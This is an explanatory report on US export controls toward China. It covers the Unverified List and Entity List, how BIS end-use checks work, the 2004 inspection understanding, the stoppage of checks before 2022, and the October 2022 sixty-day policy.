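# The US Unverified List, end-use checks in China and the 2022 sixty-day policy

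## How end-use checks, the Unverified List and the Entity List work

Export controls are a state's rules on which goods, software and technology may leave its territory and who may receive them. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover items with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR and publishes two lists of foreign parties. The Unverified List names parties whose reliability BIS tried to confirm but could not. The Entity List names parties that the US government regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy, and sellers generally need a license to send them American goods, software or technology.

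Both lists respond to a weakness in every system of export control. A state can stop goods at its own port, but it has no authority over the foreign site where they are used. Short of espionage, it can learn what happened to them only by asking the buyer for a declaration or by inspecting the site. A dishonest buyer will sign a declaration as readily as an honest one, and an inspection requires the cooperation of whoever controls the site and often the permission of the foreign government.

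### Licenses and license exceptions

Most American exports need no license, but many of them are still subject to the EAR. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide for firms selling to China, divides items subject to the regulations into two groups. The more sensitive ones appear on the Commerce Control List, each under a classification number. The rest fall into a class called EAR99, which consists mostly of low-technology consumer goods. Whether a particular sale needs a license usually depends on the item's classification, the destination, the parties to the deal and the intended use, according to the National Law Review. The EAR also apply to transfers after an item has left the United States. If a buyer in Shanghai sells an American instrument to a firm in Chengdu, the sale is an "in-country transfer", and if the buyer ships it to a third country, the shipment is a "re-export".

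Some controlled items can be exported without an application because they are covered by a license exception, which is a standing permission for a class of exports. One exception, for example, covers replacement parts and repair tools. The exporter decides whether an exception applies by confirming that the item qualifies, that the destination is eligible and that the buyer is under no restriction, and it keeps its reasoning on file. No official reviews the sale beforehand. Losing access to exceptions hurts because the exporter must then apply for a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives an average processing time of 62 days for the roughly 30,500 applications of calendar year 2025.

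### One check, from selection to follow-up

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign party to establish whether the party is what it claims to be and uses American items as declared. Under the regulations, a party's bona fides are its legitimacy and reliability. BIS makes a pre-license check while it is considering an application, before the goods ship, so officials can only assess the buyer. It makes a post-shipment verification after delivery, when the officer can also ask to see the goods. This verification can follow any sale under the EAR, including one that needed no license.

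In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its annual report. Only 54 were pre-license checks, and the other 1,786 took place after the goods had shipped. An officer who finds a problem after shipment can rarely undo the sale, but BIS can still influence the next one, which is the purpose of the lists.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, in its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), divides the procedure into five steps. The audit concerned goods that might reach Russia and Belarus, but the same procedure applies generally.

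In the first step, targeting, an analyst whom BIS calls an export compliance specialist searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky transactions, using an annual document of priorities as a guide. Specialists do not seem to be held closely to the guide. Most of those the auditors interviewed did not say whether they used it, and one did not know of it. One specialist looked for transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years, so whether a buyer ever receives a visit depends partly on who does the search. The specialists sift millions of shipping records by hand and in spreadsheets, and export control officers check less than 1 percent of exported items in a year.

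Next, the specialist tries to obtain the paperwork from the exporter, such as the license with its conditions, the invoice or bill of lading, and a description or photograph of the product. The specialist also notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, then works with the US embassy and the host government to schedule the check. In mainland China the request goes through the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). A government that dislikes a check can leave the request unanswered at this stage instead of refusing it.

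For the inspection itself the officer goes to the place where the goods should be, checks that they are there and in their declared use, and collects evidence. Officers stationed at embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the fiscal 2025 checks; elsewhere a special agent or a team may go instead. The officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings:

- **Favorable:** the end user complies fully with the license terms and the regulations.
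- **Unfavorable:** there are signs of a breach, such as diversion of the item to another user or another site.
- **Unverified:** the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company would not cooperate, because nobody could find it, or because it could not show what had happened to the item.

An unfavorable rating is based on evidence against the end user. An unverified rating means the officer could not get enough evidence to decide, so it is not a milder form of unfavorable, and an innocent end user can receive one. Unverified ratings are also more common than unfavorable ones. Of 676 checks relating mainly to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 544 ended as favorable, 38 as unfavorable and 94 as unverified.

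Back at BIS, the specialist enters the result in a case-management system and sends it to a supervisor, who decides the rating. The Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which deals with China, reports that BIS guidance allows ten days to submit a favorable result and five days for any other. The supervisor may have little evidence to review. The office's audit on Russia and Belarus found that 111 of 157 files lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in the system. When the auditors asked, specialists could supply further documents for 79 of these files, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report.

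The last step is follow-up, which a favorable rating does not require. After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the specialist puts the party on an internal Watch List, which triggers closer screening of later license applications. If the rating is unfavorable, the specialist also opens an investigative lead that may become a criminal or administrative case. If it is unverified, the specialist may nominate the party for the public Unverified List.

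BIS guidance leaves nomination to the Unverified List to staff judgment, and few cases are nominated. None of the 29 unverified checks in the auditors' sample for fiscal 2022 led to a listing, and eight of the 65 for fiscal 2023 did. Specialists admitted that they should have nominated the parties in 19 other cases. In one of these, the supposed recipient in Hong Kong had not answered the request and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody made the nomination, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover. A company's absence from the Unverified List is therefore weak evidence that it ever passed a check.

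### What the Unverified List does

Section 744.15 of the EAR governs the list. As the eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) to persons listed*, the government's continuously updated online text, gives it, BIS may list a foreign party to a transaction when it cannot complete a check satisfactorily for reasons outside the US government's control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) describes three kinds of reason, without treating them as exhaustive:

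1. BIS cannot find the party. Nobody is at the address on the export documents, and telephone calls and emails go unanswered.
2. The host government does not cooperate. Its agencies ignore the request, prevent the scheduling of a visit or refuse to schedule one in reasonable time.
3. The officer gets in, but the recipient can neither produce the goods nor document where they went.

A company that cannot account for a shipment is responsible for its own problem, but one whose government has not acted on a US request for a check may have done nothing wrong and may not know about the request. The legal consequences are the same, and an outsider often cannot tell which reason applies. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* that when BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List in October 2022, it cited the general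 rule without distinguishing between the grounds.

The Unverified List is for companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security has neither cleared nor accused. According to the Bureau, a failed check raises doubts about the party and a risk of diversion, but may not provide enough information to justify putting the party on the Entity List.

The Unverified List's three present legal effects date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013), and all apply to the exporter's side of the transaction. First, section 740.2(a)(17) suspends all license exceptions for transactions involving a listed party. The exporter therefore has to apply for a license to ship a controlled item that it could otherwise have sent after deciding for itself that an exception applied.

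Then, for any shipment that needs no license, the exporter must first obtain a signed "UVL statement" from the listed party. Under section 744.15(b), somebody with authority to bind the party legally has to sign and date it, and it must contain six things:

1. the party's name, full physical addresses and contact details, along with the signer's name and title (a post office box is not enough);
2. a promise not to use the items for any purpose that the EAR prohibit, or to pass them to a prohibited destination, use or user;
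3. a declaration of the end use, the end user and the country of final destination;
4. an agreement to cooperate with end-use checks;
5. an agreement to provide copies of the statement and of the other export records that the EAR require;
6. a certification that the signer has authority to bind the party.

The fourth item matters most. It covers every item subject to the EAR in any transaction the party took part in during the past five years, so a laboratory that signs to buy one new instrument also agrees to account for its older ones. The signer must help the check happen on time and give full and accurate information about where the goods are. This commitment has limits, because a company cannot promise that its government will cooperate, and a buyer with something to hide loses little by signing.

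One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same items between the same parties if the exporter keeps a log linking each shipment to the statement.

Finally, section 758.1(b)(8) requires the exporter to file Electronic Export Information, a record in the government's Automated Export System, for every tangible item under the EAR that goes to a listed party. According to the Commerce Department guide, exporters already have to file for every tangible Control List item going to China, whatever its value, with limited exceptions. The extra filings for China are therefore for EAR99 goods, particularly small shipments that would otherwise be exempt.

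The Unverified List does not itself create a license requirement. If a sale needs no license, it still needs none once the exporter has the required statement. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about removal requests, describes both the Unverified List and the Entity List as naming parties whose presence in a transaction requires a license, which fairly describes the Entity List but only loosely describes the Unverified List.

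BIS amends the Unverified List by publishing a rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, and can legally do so without prior notice or public comment. The changes are usually small. In October 2024, BIS added eight parties in China, Germany, Pakistan and Türkiye and removed two, according to the *Federal Register*. In April 2025, it added 18 and removed five, according to *BIS Adds and Removes Persons from the Unverified List* (2025). Six of the new entries were in Finland and five in China. Goods already in transit when BIS lists a party have about a month to arrive under the old terms.

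The procedure for getting off the Unverified List is simple in principle. The party writes to the director of BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis with evidence of its bona fides, and the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement decides. No other department takes part, and the decision is final within the agency. Section 744.15(c) commits BIS to removing a party once a completed check has verified it, which limits the official's discretion to refuse. If the host government prevents the check, BIS may accept another way of verifying the party, but the regulation makes this a limited exception and does not specify the method.

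### What the Entity List does

The Entity List starts from a different kind of claim. To add a party, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved, is involved or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This falls well short of proof in court. It does, however, call for facts about the party's conduct or about the risk it poses, whereas the Unverified List needs only an unfinished check. (Since October 2022, a host government's sustained refusal of checks can itself count as such a risk.)

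Each Entity List entry sets its own license requirement. Some cover only particular classes of goods, but many cover everything under the EAR, including EAR99 items that could go to almost any other customer without a license. The requirement applies when the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee, the final consignee or the end user, so routing a sale through a trading company does not avoid it. License exceptions are unavailable except in narrow cases, one of which concerns the safety of civil aircraft in India and Pakistan. Under the current text of section 744.16, an entry may consist of an address alone if the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion there and does not know who operates at the address.

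Each entry also states how officials will review license applications. The usual policy is a presumption of denial, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted in a September 2025 press release, although an exporter can always apply. How strictly officials have applied the presumption has depended on who holds office, so a listing can evidently either slow a company's supply of American goods or almost end it. According to the annual report, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the telecommunications company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. From the second to the fourth quarter of 2025, BIS granted 16 new licenses, for unusual situations such as winding down operations in a sanctioned country. These figures deserve some caution because the report presents the contrast as an achievement of the new leadership and doesn't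 give the number of applications or refusals.

The End-User Review Committee decides who is on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any member department may propose an addition, and the committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. The committee can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or modify its entry.

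A department that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. Because removing a company requires a unanimous vote, any one department can keep it on the list unless the others appeal successfully. Adding a company does not require unanimity, so it can be listed despite one department's objection and remain listed because a different department opposes its removal.

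A listed company may ask the committee in writing to remove it. It must argue either that it no longer engages in the conduct behind the listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that the risk has gone. The committee's decision is final unless a department appeals to the higher body, whose decision is then final. The company itself cannot appeal under the EAR. Few parties seem to request removal, and in its Federal Register notice of May 2026, BIS estimated 20 requesters for the two lists together.

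BIS can also act faster, without the committee, by informing an individual exporter that it needs a license to deal with a named foreign party. This "is informed" notice can be oral at first if necessary. Akin Gump dates this use of such notices to September 2022. The notice binds only the exporter who receives it, so competitors can keep selling to the party until BIS informs them too or the committee adds the party to the list.

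A September 2025 rule would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027.

### The same instrument under three statuses

Suppose an American manufacturer sells an optical measuring instrument to a laboratory in Wuhan. The instrument is EAR99, the laboratory does civilian research, and nothing about the order seems suspicious.

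If the laboratory is on neither list, the manufacturer screens its name against the government's lists and ships without government approval. BIS may still pick the shipment for a post-shipment verification a year later, but it probably never will.

If the laboratory is on the Unverified List, the sale still needs no license, but the manufacturer must get a UVL statement before shipping. Someone with the authority to bind the institution must sign it, declaring what the instrument is for and agreeing to checks on any American items the laboratory has dealt in over the past five years. The manufacturer keeps the statement on file, makes its electronic export filing and ships. The same statement covers reorders of the same model. These requirements add perhaps a few weeks of correspondence. Some sellers will presumably find even that too much trouble for one instrument, or take the listing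 as a warning, and the laboratory will not get the instrument from them even though no rule forbids the sale.

The listing has a greater effect on controlled goods. Suppose the laboratory also owns an American laser system that needed a license, and a component fails. The manufacturer could send an unlisted customer a replacement under the exception for parts, if its conditions were met, but it has to apply for a license when the customer is on the Unverified List. If the application takes the 2025 average time, the laser stands idle for two months. It may take longer or fail, because the same unfinished check should also have put the laboratory on the Watch List.

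If the laboratory is on the Entity List, with an entry covering all items under the EAR, the measuring instrument now needs a license. The UVL statement no longer helps, because it applies only to license-free sales. The manufacturer can apply for a license and explain that the instrument is ordinary and the research civilian, but it can expect a refusal. The replacement part for the laser faces the same presumption of denial. The laboratory could have got off the Unverified List by letting an officer in to see the equipment and finish the check. To get off the Entity List, it has to persuade every department on the committee, and a successful visit is at most evidence in its favor.

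## Inspection access in China from the 2004 understanding to the stoppage before October 2022

American officials have no legal powers in China. BIS special agents can make arrests and seize goods in the United States, but they may not conduct investigations while carrying out checks abroad, and they can visit a site in China only if the Chinese government allows it. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, MOFCOM prohibited Chinese entities in October 2007 from hosting foreign officials for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. A Chinese firm that wants to clear its name therefore can't invite an officer in without MOFCOM's approval.

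Some other governments controlled US checks less tightly than China did. When GAO compared four places in 2003, Russia and Hong Kong did not require the United States to announce its checks. India had refused access to some sites but opened every site the United States asked to visit in May of that year. China required US officials to follow a set of protocols and, according to Commerce officials, limited the number of checks each year.

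### The dispute before 2004 and the GAO study

Before 2004, the two governments disagreed about how many checks the Americans could make and which goods they could inspect. Chinese officials had for years frustrated US teams trying to confirm that computers and other licensed technology had not gone to military users, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), a State Department news report. The two sides were negotiating by September 2003, when a MOFCOM official told GAO that the new arrangement would widen the range of items open to verification.

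GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), published that January, examined whether such checks were worth having. It covered 14 "countries of concern", each of which appeared on at least five of 12 US government lists of states that might support terrorism or weapons proliferation. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 licenses for exports to these countries, including 2,644 for China, the most for any country. Commerce completed post-shipment verifications on 428 of the 7,680 licenses, or about 6 percent. GAO read the reports on all 428, surveyed the agents who had made such visits, and spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia.

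US officials had rated 82 percent of the verifications favorable, but little evidence supported many of these ratings. In 104 cases they had visited the importer instead of the company using the goods, but rated 57 of those favorable. They gave 62 favorable ratings without seeing the item. Nearly every license carried conditions on how the buyer could use the goods, yet nine of the 25 companies said that nobody had asked about these conditions, and only five had a copy. Over three quarters of the agents who answered the survey had no training in fields such as electronics, telecommunications and lasers, although these fields accounted for most of the checks.

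GAO published little about China beyond the protocols and the annual limit, and put a fuller account in a restricted version. The public version does not give the number of checks in China, so readers cannot tell from it whether the 82 percent figure holds there. It does describe one check in China that was much better than average. In February 2003, a team of Defense and Commerce engineers spent a day learning about a set of semiconductor manufacturing tools and how to tell whether their owner was complying with the license. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied.

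Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations on training and license conditions but disputed its conclusion that the checks gave only limited assurance. Julie Myers, then assistant secretary for export enforcement, replied that a verification shows where an item is and how it is being used at one point in time, and that GAO was faulting it for not monitoring compliance over the whole life of a license. She added that officials also use a check to decide whether to trust the buyer with the next license. GAO answered that these checks were described in Commerce's own guidance as the first line of defense against illegal transfers after shipment. Myers had the stronger argument about what a single visit can prove, but even a check with that limited purpose requires access to the site, which was the problem in China.

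### The understanding of April 2004

The two governments finished negotiating in April 2004 at a meeting of the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, a regular US-China forum. Kenneth Juster, the under secretary who ran BIS, and Ma Xiuhong, a vice minister at MOFCOM, exchanged letters setting out what officials call the End-Use Visit Understanding. BIS's proposed rule *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls for the People's Republic* (2006) confirms the exchange of letters and states that they cover both pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications.

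The text is classified. What outsiders know of its terms comes from auditors, officials and a few documents produced while carrying it out.

China accepted more checks than before and a procedure for scheduling them. The United States agreed to make its requests through MOFCOM. Whether it promised anything else is not public, but Juster said in general terms in an October 2004 speech that the United States can be more flexible in licensing when a country gives the access needed for end-use checks, but not when it denies access. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its annual report for fiscal 2004 that the understanding should increase exports of controlled goods to China. The bureau already approved more licenses for China than for any other country, with 1,336 that year.

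The understanding also depends on End-User Statements, which MOFCOM issues and exporters must obtain for licensed items above a certain value. Each statement identifies the importer, the exporter, the end user, the intended use, and the quantity and value of the goods, so MOFCOM has a record of the deal before US officials ask for an inspection. In 2006, BIS proposed extending the requirement from goods controlled for national security to all licensed items worth more than $5,000, to make checks easier to arrange. By 2008 the threshold was $50,000.

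A leaked US embassy cable, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, shows how the procedure worked in one case. In 2006 an American firm applied for a license to sell four heat exchangers, worth $972,500, to a chemical company in Zhejiang province. They were controlled because such equipment can help make chemical weapons. On August 8 the export control officer in Beijing asked MOFCOM to arrange a pre-license visit. MOFCOM replied on August 24 and set the visit for August 31, 23 days after the request. One of its own officials accompanied the officer. A week's notice does little harm before the goods are delivered, but after delivery it could give the buyer enough time to move a machine or put one back.

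A December 2023 review of BIS's work by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made two more terms public. The United States must request a check within 180 days of shipment, while in other countries it can generally carry one out up to five years afterward. Each check also still needs China's consent, so the understanding gives the United States no right of entry. The committee's account relies heavily on an article by Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department official who had spent nearly 14 years reviewing technology exports and was a severe critic of BIS.

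A dispute over the Validated End-User program suggests that the understanding does not cover some transactions. BIS opened the program in 2007 to let approved Chinese companies receive certain controlled goods without individual licenses. These companies had to agree to on-site reviews, but because they needed no licenses, they had no End-User Statements. BIS could use the 2004 procedure only by asking them to obtain the statements voluntarily. If MOFCOM arranges visits only for shipments with a statement, small licensed sales and the much larger volume of unlicensed trade are hard to inspect. US regulations now treat Hong Kong as part of China, but when GAO visited in 2003, officers could make checks there without telling the authorities.

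Neither government has published the yearly limit on checks, if one survived, the grounds on which MOFCOM may refuse them, or any list of sites closed to visitors. The number of completed visits had been public, but it became secret for a time. In 2008 Commerce barred GAO from printing the figure for China, saying it would help violators.

### Early praise and early failures

US officials were pleased at first. In October 2004 Juster told reporters that teams were visiting sites on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions. The following April, Lichtenbaum (2005), then acting head of BIS, told two House committees in *Testimony of The Honorable Peter Lichtenbaum* that China had so far "fully adhered" to the understanding. Both men were vouching for their own agency's agreement within a year of its signing, and neither said how many visits had taken place. The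 absence of diversions is also weak evidence, because the agents in GAO's study had often approved shipments they never saw. Still, the agency had stopped complaining about access after years of doing so, which probably reflects a real improvement.

BIS was not making full use of the limited access China had allowed. In March 2006 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* reported that five of the China licenses reviewed had been approved on condition that the goods be verified after shipment, and that BIS had made none of the five checks. Another 11 licenses required technical reports from the exporter or end user, but nobody with technical knowledge had reviewed the reports. In Hong Kong, officers had checked goods that could have gone on to mainland China without a license and neglected goods that needed one.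 The inspector general blamed this mainly on poor research before the visits and poor sharing of intelligence, and recommended that BIS's enforcement officers start tracking the verification conditions.

The shortfall seems to have lasted. Between fiscal 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licenses for semiconductor equipment and materials going to China, and 903 of them required a post-shipment verification. GAO found in 2008 that such verifications remained limited, though it could not publish the number of checks.

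China's 2007 ban on unapproved visits and its bargaining over validated end users are both consistent with the position that foreign officials may inspect Chinese companies only by agreement with the Chinese government. MOFCOM did not object to inspections as such, but a senior official there told GAO in March 2008 that reviews of validated end users should follow either the 2004 understanding or a new agreement for the purpose. China asked BIS not to approve any more companies until the two sides had settled the terms. BIS requested one review as a stopgap, and the two ministries then agreed to postpone it while they negotiated. BIS was not ready either, as its officer in Beijing knew of no procedures for conducting such a review. MOFCOM agreed in early 2009 to let BIS make site visits under the program, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods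 to China*.

### From delay to stoppage

From 2016 to 2021, BIS made an average of 55 checks a year in China, against roughly 4,000 active licenses. The House committee took this number, too, from Coonen. Its staff separately obtained data showing that more than 100 days could pass between a request and the visit. That is over four times as long as the Zhejiang chemical company's case took in 2006, although one quick case and one slow extreme are little evidence of the typical wait.

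By 2019 BIS was responding publicly. That April it added 37 universities, companies and other parties in mainland China to the Unverified List. In February 2022 it added another 33 Chinese parties, including two units of WuXi Biologics, a large contract drug manufacturer. As usual, outsiders could not tell which parties were only waiting for MOFCOM to schedule a visit. MOFCOM condemned the 2022 listings, accused the US government of using export controls as a political weapon, and called on it to correct its mistake and return to cooperation.

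The checks stopped between the two rounds of listings. Kevin J. Kurland, the senior career official in BIS's enforcement branch, told a Senate subcommittee that before BIS changed its policy on October 7, 2022, China had not allowed a check "in over two years" (*Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, 2024). If his statement is accurate, the last check took place no later than early October 2020.

Coonen's average of 55 checks a year can be reconciled with this account. Over six years it amounts to 330 checks, and if almost all of them took place before the autumn of 2020, BIS must have been making 70 or more a year while it had access. A small inspection program was therefore operating, with delays and some failures, until it stopped abruptly rather than gradually declining.

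The other figures come from a 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, which counted 84 post-shipment verifications in each of fiscal 2020 and 2021, and 62 in fiscal 2022. The last two years almost exactly match the period in which Kurland said there were no checks. But the auditors combined mainland China with Hong Kong, and they counted verifications that BIS had selected, including some that no officer carried out. BIS can also close a request as unverified when the host government ignores it. The figures are therefore consistent with a complete stoppage on the mainland, but they can't confirm one.

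Kurland's wording seems slightly too strong. On the day BIS announced its new policy, it removed several Chinese parties, including one of the WuXi units, from the Unverified List because it had been able to verify them. Some visits had presumably taken place earlier in 2022, before the sixty-day deadline existed.

### Pandemic restrictions or deliberate obstruction

COVID-19 is the obvious innocent explanation for the stoppage. China closed its borders to most foreigners in March 2020 and kept strict quarantine rules until the end of 2022, and a local outbreak could shut a city with little notice. Inspections are hard to do remotely because the officer has to see the equipment and read its serial number. When its two units were listed, WuXi Biologics told investors that the pandemic had prevented the American visits. The timing also fits, because the stoppage began during the first year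 of the pandemic.

The pandemic doesn't fully explain the stoppage. BIS's officers for the mainland were posted in Beijing, so closed borders alone did not keep them from factories there or a train ride away. People could move around most of China fairly freely for much of 2021, yet in two years the ministry found no suitable week for a check at any site in the country. The trouble had also begun before the pandemic, as the April 2019 listings came months before the first known infection.

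Beijing also had a motive to stop the visits. In 2004 Juster had offered more flexible licensing in return for access. By 2020 the United States had put Huawei and many other Chinese companies on the Entity List and was tightening its controls, so China could no longer expect easier trade in return for successful visits. MOFCOM could withdraw cooperation with little risk by leaving requests unanswered, and the pandemic gave it a reason that was hard to disprove. The claim that Beijing chose to stop the visits is inferred from these incentives, since no public document shows an instruction to do so.

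BIS completed over 130 checks in China in the year after it threatened consequences, which supporters of the obstruction theory cite as evidence. This is suggestive, but China abandoned its COVID restrictions in December 2022, two months after the threat, and the recovery would look much the same under either explanation. The visits that apparently took place earlier in 2022 are more informative because they came while the restrictions were still severe, which suggests that MOFCOM could arrange inspections during the pandemic when it wanted to. They also came after the February listings had hurt prominent Chinese companies.

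The most likely explanation is that the pandemic caused the first interruption and MOFCOM then had little reason to end it until the listings. Records of the date, location and reply for each inspection request would settle much of the question, but neither government has released them.

### The House committee's criticism

The House committee's majority faulted the terms of the understanding itself. It argued that inspectors should arrive as soon as possible after a request, ideally within 24 hours, because a company with months of notice can conceal a violation. It also objected to the 180-day limit, because once that period has passed, a buyer can divert the goods knowing that the Americans can no longer request a check. The committee quoted Coonen's judgment that the agreement "serves as an invitation for diversion", and it recommended that Commerce either renegotiate the terms or restrict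 exports to China more heavily.

The argument about the 180 days is persuasive if the limit is as Coonen described it. GAO's findings from two decades earlier also support it, because a favorable visit shows only where an item was that day. The committee is less careful elsewhere. It says the understanding allows only one full-time export control officer in China, then refers in the next paragraph to the two officers there. Kurland's testimony lists two in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. China is also unlikely to grant a foreign inspector anything close to a 24-hour deadline.

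Hardly anyone has publicly defended the 180-day limit or the long waits. Over the years, BIS has instead defended the value of having an arrangement at all. Myers argued in 2003 that checks are one tool among several, alongside license reviews, intelligence and prosecutions, so a restricted check can still contribute. In 2008 Commerce told GAO that the understanding provided a framework for all its export control inspections in China. Kurland replied a few weeks after the committee published its review that pressure had made the existing arrangement work better, and that the deadlines had "led directly to improved cooperation".

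BIS also cannot improve the terms by itself, because new ones would need the agreement of the same ministry that had left requests unanswered. If the United States abandoned the understanding without a replacement, its officers would have no agreed procedure for end-use checks on the mainland. The committee's alternative, heavier export restrictions, does not need China's consent, but it would further reduce the trade that gave China a reason to admit inspectors in 2004.

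## The October 2022 rule and its two sixty-day deadlines

BIS could not rewrite the 2004 understanding without China's agreement, but it could decide what would happen when MOFCOM left a request unanswered. On October 7, 2022, it issued a regulation that let the End-User Review Committee put a company on the Entity List because the company's government had prevented a check. In a memorandum issued that day, Matthew Axelrod, then assistant secretary for export enforcement, told his staff how long to wait before acting. BIS also announced sweeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that day, and these overshadowed the change, as ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) observed.

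The regulation gives BIS the legal power but sets no deadline. The sixty-day deadlines appear only in the memorandum, which gives BIS no new power. BIS has to publish a new rule in the *Federal Register* to change the regulation, but an assistant secretary can replace the memorandum with another.

### What the regulation changed

Section 744.11 of the EAR lists the grounds for adding a company to the Entity List and gives examples. The example on failed checks covered only the company's own conduct before October 2022, such as refusing entry, giving false information or stalling until the check was useless. That example is still in the regulation, and it requires a link between the company's conduct and the check's failure. The committee cited conduct of this kind in September 2025 when it listed AR Sales, an Indian company. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, AR Sales had diverted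 or tried to divert American goods to Russia, and its "dilatory, evasive, or misleading behavior" had prevented checks or made them inaccurate.

The 2022 amendment added a second example, which requires no such link. It applies when a host government's sustained lack of cooperation prevents a check on a company already on the Unverified List. BIS also changed the section's heading and introduction to cover companies "at significant risk" of acting against American interests. It added that a company may pose such a risk "through certain circumstances that may be outside of its own control".

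In everyday speech, a company that poses a risk has usually done something to suggest it. Here the risk is that American goods delivered to the company will reach a prohibited user without BIS finding out, which can happen at a company with honest managers and a clean record. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued for this reading in four steps:

1. End-use checks reduce the risk of diversion.
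2. When BIS cannot make them in good time, it is less able to prevent diversion or settle its doubts about a buyer.
3. A foreign government that persistently and deliberately prevents a check is therefore acting against American interests.
4. A company that cannot receive a timely check may itself be at significant risk of involvement in activities against those interests.

The fourth step is the weakest because the government commits the harmful act in the third step, while the company only owns the building that the inspectors could not enter. BIS connects the government's act to the company by treating its own lack of information about the company as if it showed how much risk the company poses.

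BIS's explanation and the regulation also differ on intent. The explanation refers to "sustained and deliberate" prevention, but the regulation requires only a sustained lack of cooperation. The committee therefore does not have to prove that MOFCOM meant to obstruct, which would have been hard during the pandemic.

BIS called the amendment a clarification. Akin Gump described it as a new criterion and pointed out that the EAR had never before explicitly linked a host government's refusal to the Entity List. Akin Gump's description seems more accurate, because an official applying the older example would have looked for something the company had done, and this was no longer necessary after October 7.

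The new example covers only companies on the Unverified List, so a company should normally spend some time there before it is added to the Entity List. The general sentence about host governments does not have this condition, and the examples are only illustrative, so the committee could probably add a company to the Entity List directly. Under the memorandum, the normal practice is to use the two lists in turn.

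### The timetable in the memorandum

The memorandum, "Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks", requires that checks be "scheduled and conducted promptly" (Edwards, *New BIS Policy Cracks Down on Uncooperative Foreign Governments*, 2022). Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2022) gives the fullest public summary of its terms. If no check takes place within sixty days of a request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the company is listed because its government prevented the check, and another sixty days pass without one, BIS starts the process of moving it to the Entity List. After a favorable check at any point, BIS begins removing the company from whichever list it is on.

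Suppose BIS asks MOFCOM on January 9, 2023, to arrange a visit to a company that is on neither list, and MOFCOM never replies. Suppose also that BIS needs two weeks to prepare and publish an Unverified List rule.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 9 | BIS requests the check |
| 60 | March 10 | First deadline passes; BIS starts the Unverified List process |
| 74 | March 24 | The company goes on the Unverified List |
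| 134 | May 23 | Second deadline passes; BIS starts the Entity List process |
| 164 | June 22 | The committee votes by this date, if the chair circulated the proposal on May 23 and the members have not agreed to wait |

The two waiting periods add up to 120 days, and the official steps between and after them add more time. Akin Gump estimated that a party on neither the Unverified List nor the Entity List could end up on the Entity List in a little over four months at the earliest.

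By the standard of earlier checks in China, sixty days was feasible but demanding. MOFCOM took 23 days to arrange the 2006 visit to the Zhejiang chemical company, but House committee staff later found waits of more than 100 days. Under the 2022 policy, a wait that long would have put a company on the Unverified List before the officer arrived, so the policy penalized slow cooperation as well as refusal.

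The first sixty days usually pass without public notice, because BIS does not publish its requests. The company and its American suppliers may not know that one is pending. The pressure then falls mainly on MOFCOM, which has the request and can work out the deadline. Once BIS publishes a rule adding the company to the Unverified List, the company, its suppliers and its investors all know there is a problem, and the company has a strong reason to ask MOFCOM for a visit. Akin Gump advised companies to ask their foreign partners about pending requests, because otherwise they would have little time to adjust.

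For parties already on the Unverified List because of their governments, the memorandum started the second sixty-day period on October 7, 2022, and it ended on December 6. Companies that BIS added on October 7 therefore had the same deadline for completing a check as companies it had listed in April 2019. The earlier group had spent three and a half years on the list without any announced risk that an unfinished check would move them to the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reports that in the week of the deadline, Under Secretary Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, credited the policy with a "change in attitude" at MOFCOM. The committee made its first additions under the policy later that month.

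### Where officials kept their discretion

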